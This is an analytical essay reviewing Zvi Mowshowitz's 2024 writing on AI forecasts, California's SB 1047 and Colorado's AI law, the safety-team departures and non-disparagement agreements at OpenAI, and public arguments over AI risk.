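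The 86% figure that Zvi had cited against the rumor about Meta's largest Llama 3 model came from traders on the site Manifold. They were betting on whether Meta would release the model's weights, which would let anyone download and run it. Meta released them as Llama 3.1 405B, so the traders had favored the correct outcome, although a single result can't show whether 86% was the right probability. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi expected the model's direct effects to be positive. Hyperdimensional's *Llama 3.1 and the Path Forward* welcomed it as the first open model the post's author was happy to use every day.

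In #65, Zvi also quoted a forecast by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Clinton gave "maybe 50% odds" that within six to nine months Anthropic would reach ASL-3, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards because misuse of a model could be catastrophic. Zvi did not say when Clinton wrote this, but he quoted it on May 23, 2024, so the nine months ended by late February 2025. Anthropic did not reach ASL-3 in that time. It first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Traders did better, having put the chance of ASL-3 by the end of 2024 at 25%.

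Clinton was more confident, at 85%, that within 6 to 18 months language models would be able to work through most open-source code and identify vulnerabilities, using considerable computing power. That window closed by November 2025. In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. In August 2025, the finalists in a US government contest ran AI systems over open-source projects and found 18 real flaws beyond those the organizers had planted. Clinton had the direction and the timing about right. It is harder to say whether the systems of 2025 could have handled "most" open-source code, because nobody had run them on close to that much.

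## How the arguments over regulation and AI risk developed

In most of what he wrote about regulation, Zvi doubted that governments could always wait to see whether a forecast about AI was right. In *AI #58* he discussed a piece by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who thought that technology policy was no harder than any other policy that takes expertise, and that governments could watch how a product affects people and adjust the rules. Zvi agreed, as long as there is time to correct a mistake. He thought an AI would need rules in advance if it was too dangerous even to train and test, or if nobody could withdraw it after its release.

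### Federal guidance and a model bill

The same issue covered new White House guidance on how federal agencies may use AI. Before using a system that affects people's rights or safety, an agency must assess the risks and be ready to give the system up if it can't reduce them enough. Zvi took this from a long quotation by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Zvi found the official fact sheet hard to interpret and, despite his "read the bill" rule, chose not to read the full policy for lack of time.

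He also discussed a comparison of European and American thresholds for regulating AI models by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models often set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train one. The European Union's AI Act set it at 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set it ten times higher, at 10^26. The European threshold could cover many more companies than Europe had probably expected. Zvi was not very worried about this because those companies would have to do very little.

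A week later he had something much more demanding to read. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had drafted a model bill that would create a federal agency for advanced AI and sort systems into four tiers:

- **Low concern**, at first anything trained with fewer than 10^24 operations: no restrictions.
- **Medium concern**: the developer registers its training plan, tests the system every month, and stops if it scores too high on certain benchmarks.
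- **High concern**: the developer needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the finished model, and its release.
- **Extremely high concern**: the agency would write the rules later. Zvi took this to mean that nobody could build such a system for now.

In *RTFB: On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* (2024), Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section and called it "forceful, flawed and thoughtful". He supported monitoring, permits and criminal penalties for people who knowingly defied the rules. But he thought the 10^24 threshold was too low, and he disliked the plan to score each application partly on the applicant's reputation, because a company could spend heavily on a system without knowing what would get it approved, and officials could use their discretion to keep out newcomers or people they disliked.

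The post also discusses the severability clause, which covers what happens if a court strikes down part of the law. Zvi had skipped it because he assumed it was standard, until the policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt attacked it as a claim that AI is too scary for the constitution to apply. Zvi disliked the clause when he first read it, but on reflection decided it was sensible, including a passage under which courts would amend any unconstitutional part instead of striking it down. He asked whether all laws shouldn't work that way. American judges generally regard rewriting a statute as the legislature's job, so Mittelsteadt's objection was stronger than Zvi allowed.

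### SB 1047 and the derivative-model problem

SB 1047 was narrower. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024 to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much computation in 2024. Zvi thought probably no model then available qualified. The developer of a covered model would have to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, test it, and provide "reasonable assurance" that it could not enable certain catastrophes. These included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Nobody would need the state's permission to train or release a model.

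Few people paid attention to SB 1047 until late April, when a rumor that legislators were fast-tracking it set off a wave of objections on X and Substack. Zvi thought the rumor was probably false. In *AI #62*, he referred readers to his post *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), where he answered every objection he could find. He also wrote an article for the magazine Asterisk, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*

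Some objections to SB 1047 were easy to answer. Critics warned that a developer could go to jail for a mistake on a form, but perjury requires a deliberate lie, and Zvi found that federal courts in California had convicted only nine people in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. That figure leaves out state courts, which would have handled charges under the bill. A LessWrong commenter replied that governments turn to rarely used laws when they want to punish someone. That is a fair worry about prosecutors, but it applies to every form people sign under penalty of perjury.

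Zvi had a serious objection of his own, to the bill's treatment of derivative models, meaning models that a developer makes by modifying an existing one. The problem arises in steps:

1. A company that trains a covered model from scratch takes on all the duties in the bill.
2. A company that modifies someone else's model has no duties, because they stay with the original developer.
3. The bill set no limit on how much further training counts as modification.
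4. A company could therefore start with Meta's largest Llama 3 model, put another 10^27 operations into it, and produce something far more powerful that was still, legally, a derivative of Llama.
5. Read literally, the bill would leave that company free of any obligation and make Meta answerable for a model it had not built.

This reading of the law was bad for both sides of the debate. It would let a reckless developer escape the law by starting from any suitable open model, and it would make a careful developer who released a model openly responsible for whatever others turned it into. Zvi expected courts to reject the reading as absurd but saw no reason to take that risk.

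He proposed a compute threshold as the solution. If the new developer used more than 25% of the original training compute, or more than 10^26 operations, whichever was lower, the result would count as a new model and the duties would pass to the new developer. For an original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Below the threshold, the original developer would remain responsible. Some advocates of open models wanted to end that responsibility, but Zvi thought this would defeat the purpose of the bill, since a model's safety on release hardly matters if someone can make it dangerous in an hour for $100.

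Charles Foster, one of the critics, pointed out that a threshold doesn't cover every case. Suppose one company releases a safe model, another releases an unsafe one, and a third cheaply combines them. The first company has done nothing wrong. Zvi therefore proposed a second amendment, under which a model would count as hazardous only if it made a catastrophe much easier than with models already known to be safe.

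### The case against the bill

The best argument against SB 1047 was about open models, which anyone can download and change. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Hoover Institution who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made it in February in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, which warned that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". A developer can't stop strangers from removing the safeguards on a model they have downloaded. If the developer must guarantee that nobody will misuse any cheaply modified version, it can't safely release a powerful open model. Zvi criticized the article, and Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, which also recommended Zvi's blog and called him "consistently thoughtful and probing".

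Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, cited the FBI's estimate that cybercrime cost about $12.5 billion in 2023. He calculated that if 5% of criminals used the best open model, it would play a part in $625 million of damage. That would exceed the bill's threshold even if those criminals would have done just as much harm without the model. Another critic, John David Pressman, argued that any technology that helps nearly everyone will help criminals too, so a fixed limit on harm is really a limit on how useful a technology can be. He wanted regulators to weigh the harm against the benefits.

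Zvi answered Pope well, pointing out that the $500 million threshold applied to attacks on critical infrastructure, which excludes ordinary fraud, and that the model had to make the harm significantly easier to cause. He still suggested clearer wording. Jessica Taylor, another critic, thought no developer could honestly give "reasonable assurance" while users could still get around every model's safeguards. Zvi's reply to her was less convincing. He said the phrase comes from auditing and means high confidence, short of certainty, but he relied on Claude Opus, whose answer matched his own understanding, when a lawyer would have been a better source.

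He rejected Pressman's proposal to weigh costs and benefits after the fact, because a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. He largely accepted the critics' prediction about open models, writing that the bill might limit how capable they could be if models became dangerous enough and nobody found a way to secure them. He thought that limit would be correct. If someone could cheaply make a powerful model dangerous, he asked, "why do you think I should allow you to release such a model?" He also told readers who saw no serious danger in future AI that they should oppose the bill. The disagreement was over the size of the risk, which redrafting the bill could not have settled.

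### From the Senate vote to the veto

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May. In #65 Zvi reported the vote and quoted at length from an open letter in which Wiener denied that the bill would require licenses, allow private lawsuits or send anyone to prison for releasing a model. Wiener also said he was considering changes to the definition of derivative models. Zvi approved of most of the bill but considered that definition a "potential showstopper".

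He was much harsher about SB24-205, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Governor Jared Polis had just signed with reservations. Ball had criticized its vague wording, but Zvi was more worried about its purpose. He expected that companies would have to tell people that AI had played a part in every meaningful decision about them, much as European privacy law fills websites with notices. He thought society could deal with the harms as they arose. He welcomed a few provisions, such as the requirement for AI systems to identify themselves, and doubted that anyone could enforce the worst ones. He was frustrated that a law much harder to comply with than SB 1047 had caused so little outrage.

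His comparison of the costs is reasonable, since SB 1047 would have affected only a handful of very rich companies. But he wrote that Colorado's requirements applied regardless of a company's size, when the law exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from some duties, including regular impact assessments. He also said almost nothing about the people the law was meant to protect, such as job and loan applicants. The prospect that society will fix a faulty system later may not comfort someone it has already turned down for a mortgage.

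In June Wiener amended SB 1047 so that it would apply only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A model would also stop counting as derivative once a new developer had added 25% of the original's training compute. Zvi had suggested the 25% figure, although Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was backing the bill, had proposed a similar rule. The debate also improved between #64, which had a section titled "Lying about SB 1047", and #68, which Zvi titled "Remarkably Reasonable Reactions". By #70 he had only a brief update on the bill.

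The state Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *In Support of SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding bill by Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

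### The departures from OpenAI

While legislators debated what to require of AI companies, OpenAI was losing people who worked on safety. In #60, Zvi reported that it had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

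In mid-May Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left as well, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company had founded it in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI smarter than humans, and had promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Sutskever wished the company well. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

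Zvi gathered all this in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). He counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, including the two OpenAI had fired. To show that the pattern was older, he asked three chatbots to name the ten most important people who had ever worked on AGI safety at the company, and more than 70% of those named had left. This is poor evidence, because chatbots favor famous people and several of those listed became famous for what they did after leaving, such as founding Anthropic. But he also named the five people on the lists who remained, and by the end of 2024 all of them except Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left or announced their departure.

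The post is strongest on why former OpenAI employees had said so little. Much of their pay came as a form of equity. When they joined, they agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose that equity, including the part they had already earned. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, but Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the document OpenAI gave them also banned them from criticizing the company for life and from telling anyone about the ban. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting at risk equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

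Altman apologized, saying he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Zvi didn't believe the first claim and thought the second proved nothing, since OpenAI didn't need to carry out a threat that almost everyone gave in to. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents containing similar provisions, and OpenAI released most former employees from the ban. Zvi concluded that the former employees' earlier silence could no longer count as a sign that all was well. He also saw the episode as an argument for SB 1047's whistleblower protections, which, according to Hendrycks, Altman had supported.

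### Dean Ball's defense of the decision

In #65 Zvi discussed Ball's argument that OpenAI had been right to close the Superalignment team, calling it by far the most thoughtful version of that argument he had seen. Ball thought that a separate safety team tends to set itself against the rest of the company and end up checking boxes and policing colleagues. He thought safety work other than basic research would be better spread across all the teams, so that everyone cared about its purpose.

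Zvi gave three reasons for disagreeing:

1. Superalignment *was* doing basic research. It was preparing for a kind of failure that current products don't have, so it made no sense to scatter its members among product teams.
2. OpenAI wasn't moving the resources to safety work elsewhere. It was moving them to making models more capable, after failing to deliver much of what it had promised.
3. The safety work that remained was about making present models behave, using methods that Leike himself did not expect to work on much smarter ones.

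The first reply is the strongest because it relies on an exception Ball himself made. Zvi's evidence for the second was Leike's statement and a TechCrunch report, based on a source from the team, that OpenAI had often refused requests for a fraction of the promised computing power. The third depends on a prediction that Ball didn't share. Ball believed the leading companies had made "meaningful progress" on the technical problem and that the deeper problem was political, in that people want different things. Zvi answered that human politics relies on facts about humans, and that AI systems that are smarter than people and can copy themselves freely would break it. He had doubts about the team's approach but thought the team might have corrected course with enough support.

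OpenAI put John Schulman, one of its founders, in charge of the safety work it had dispersed across its teams. He left in August, and that month Fortune (2024) listed him among eight more departures from the company's AGI safety researchers. According to Kokotajlo, resignations had decimated the group. People leave jobs for many reasons, but a company can't spread safety work across its teams if the people who know how to do it keep leaving.

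The story continued through June. Helen Toner, one of the board members who had fired Altman the previous November, said in an interview Zvi covered in #66 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Aschenbrenner then published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would have to take charge of it. Zvi covered the essays in several companion posts. Aschenbrenner also gave his own account of his firing, linking it to a memo he had written about OpenAI's weak security. In May, Zvi had called the alleged leak technical and apparently harmless. Aschenbrenner's account supported that view, though he was not a neutral witness.

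### Persuasion and worry

Both disputes depended on whether AI might kill everyone. In *AI #58*, Eliezer Yudkowsky admitted that a garbled version of his proposals might only lead the US government to build the fatal system a year later than Google would have. Zvi replied that if any such system would be fatal, delay is good and it hardly matters who builds it. He was baffled by people who expected permanent tyranny from a government's superintelligence but no danger from one that everybody could use. They could answer that many rival systems would keep one another in check, a possibility he didn't discuss there.

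Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for a few days after the board fired Altman, was the source of the main entries on persuasion in #65. Shear wrote that the first rule of building things that can destroy the world is not to do it, and was surprised by how many people objected. Zvi said such arguments were a large part of why he needed a section on rhetoric. But the people who objected may have agreed with the rule and doubted that AI could destroy the world.

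In a second exchange, Shear remarked that people can dismiss without evidence any claim made without evidence, and Ryan Shea replied that this applied to prophecies of AI doom. Shear answered that it applied equally to the claim that a self-improving AI would be harmless, and that there was plenty of evidence that self-reinforcing processes can be dangerous. Zvi thought the exchange captured a whole class of argument, with each man trying to put the burden of proof on the other. Shear had the stronger case, because Shea conceded that there was *some* reason to worry, and with stakes this high even a small chance of disaster matters.

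Zvi also defended people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. Leike had put it at 10% to 90%, which Zvi considered more informative than "I don't know" or a flat 50% because it rules out near-certainty in either direction.

Tyler Cowen claimed that May 2024 would be remembered as the month the AI safety movement died, and he stood by this when Zvi asked. The movement did lose ground at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team came to an end that month. But it gained support among legislators. In the same month, the California Senate passed SB 1047 almost unanimously, and Britain's Labour Party, which was about to win an election, promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models.

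People who were not worried about AI risk often rejected the premise. After Leike resigned, Meta's Yann LeCun wrote that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, and compared Leike's urgency to demanding in 1925 that engineers make transatlantic jets safe. Zvi quoted this in *OpenAI: Exodus* and mocked it without responding to the argument. He could have replied that engineers learned to make planes safe by studying crashes, and that this method requires people to survive the failures they study.
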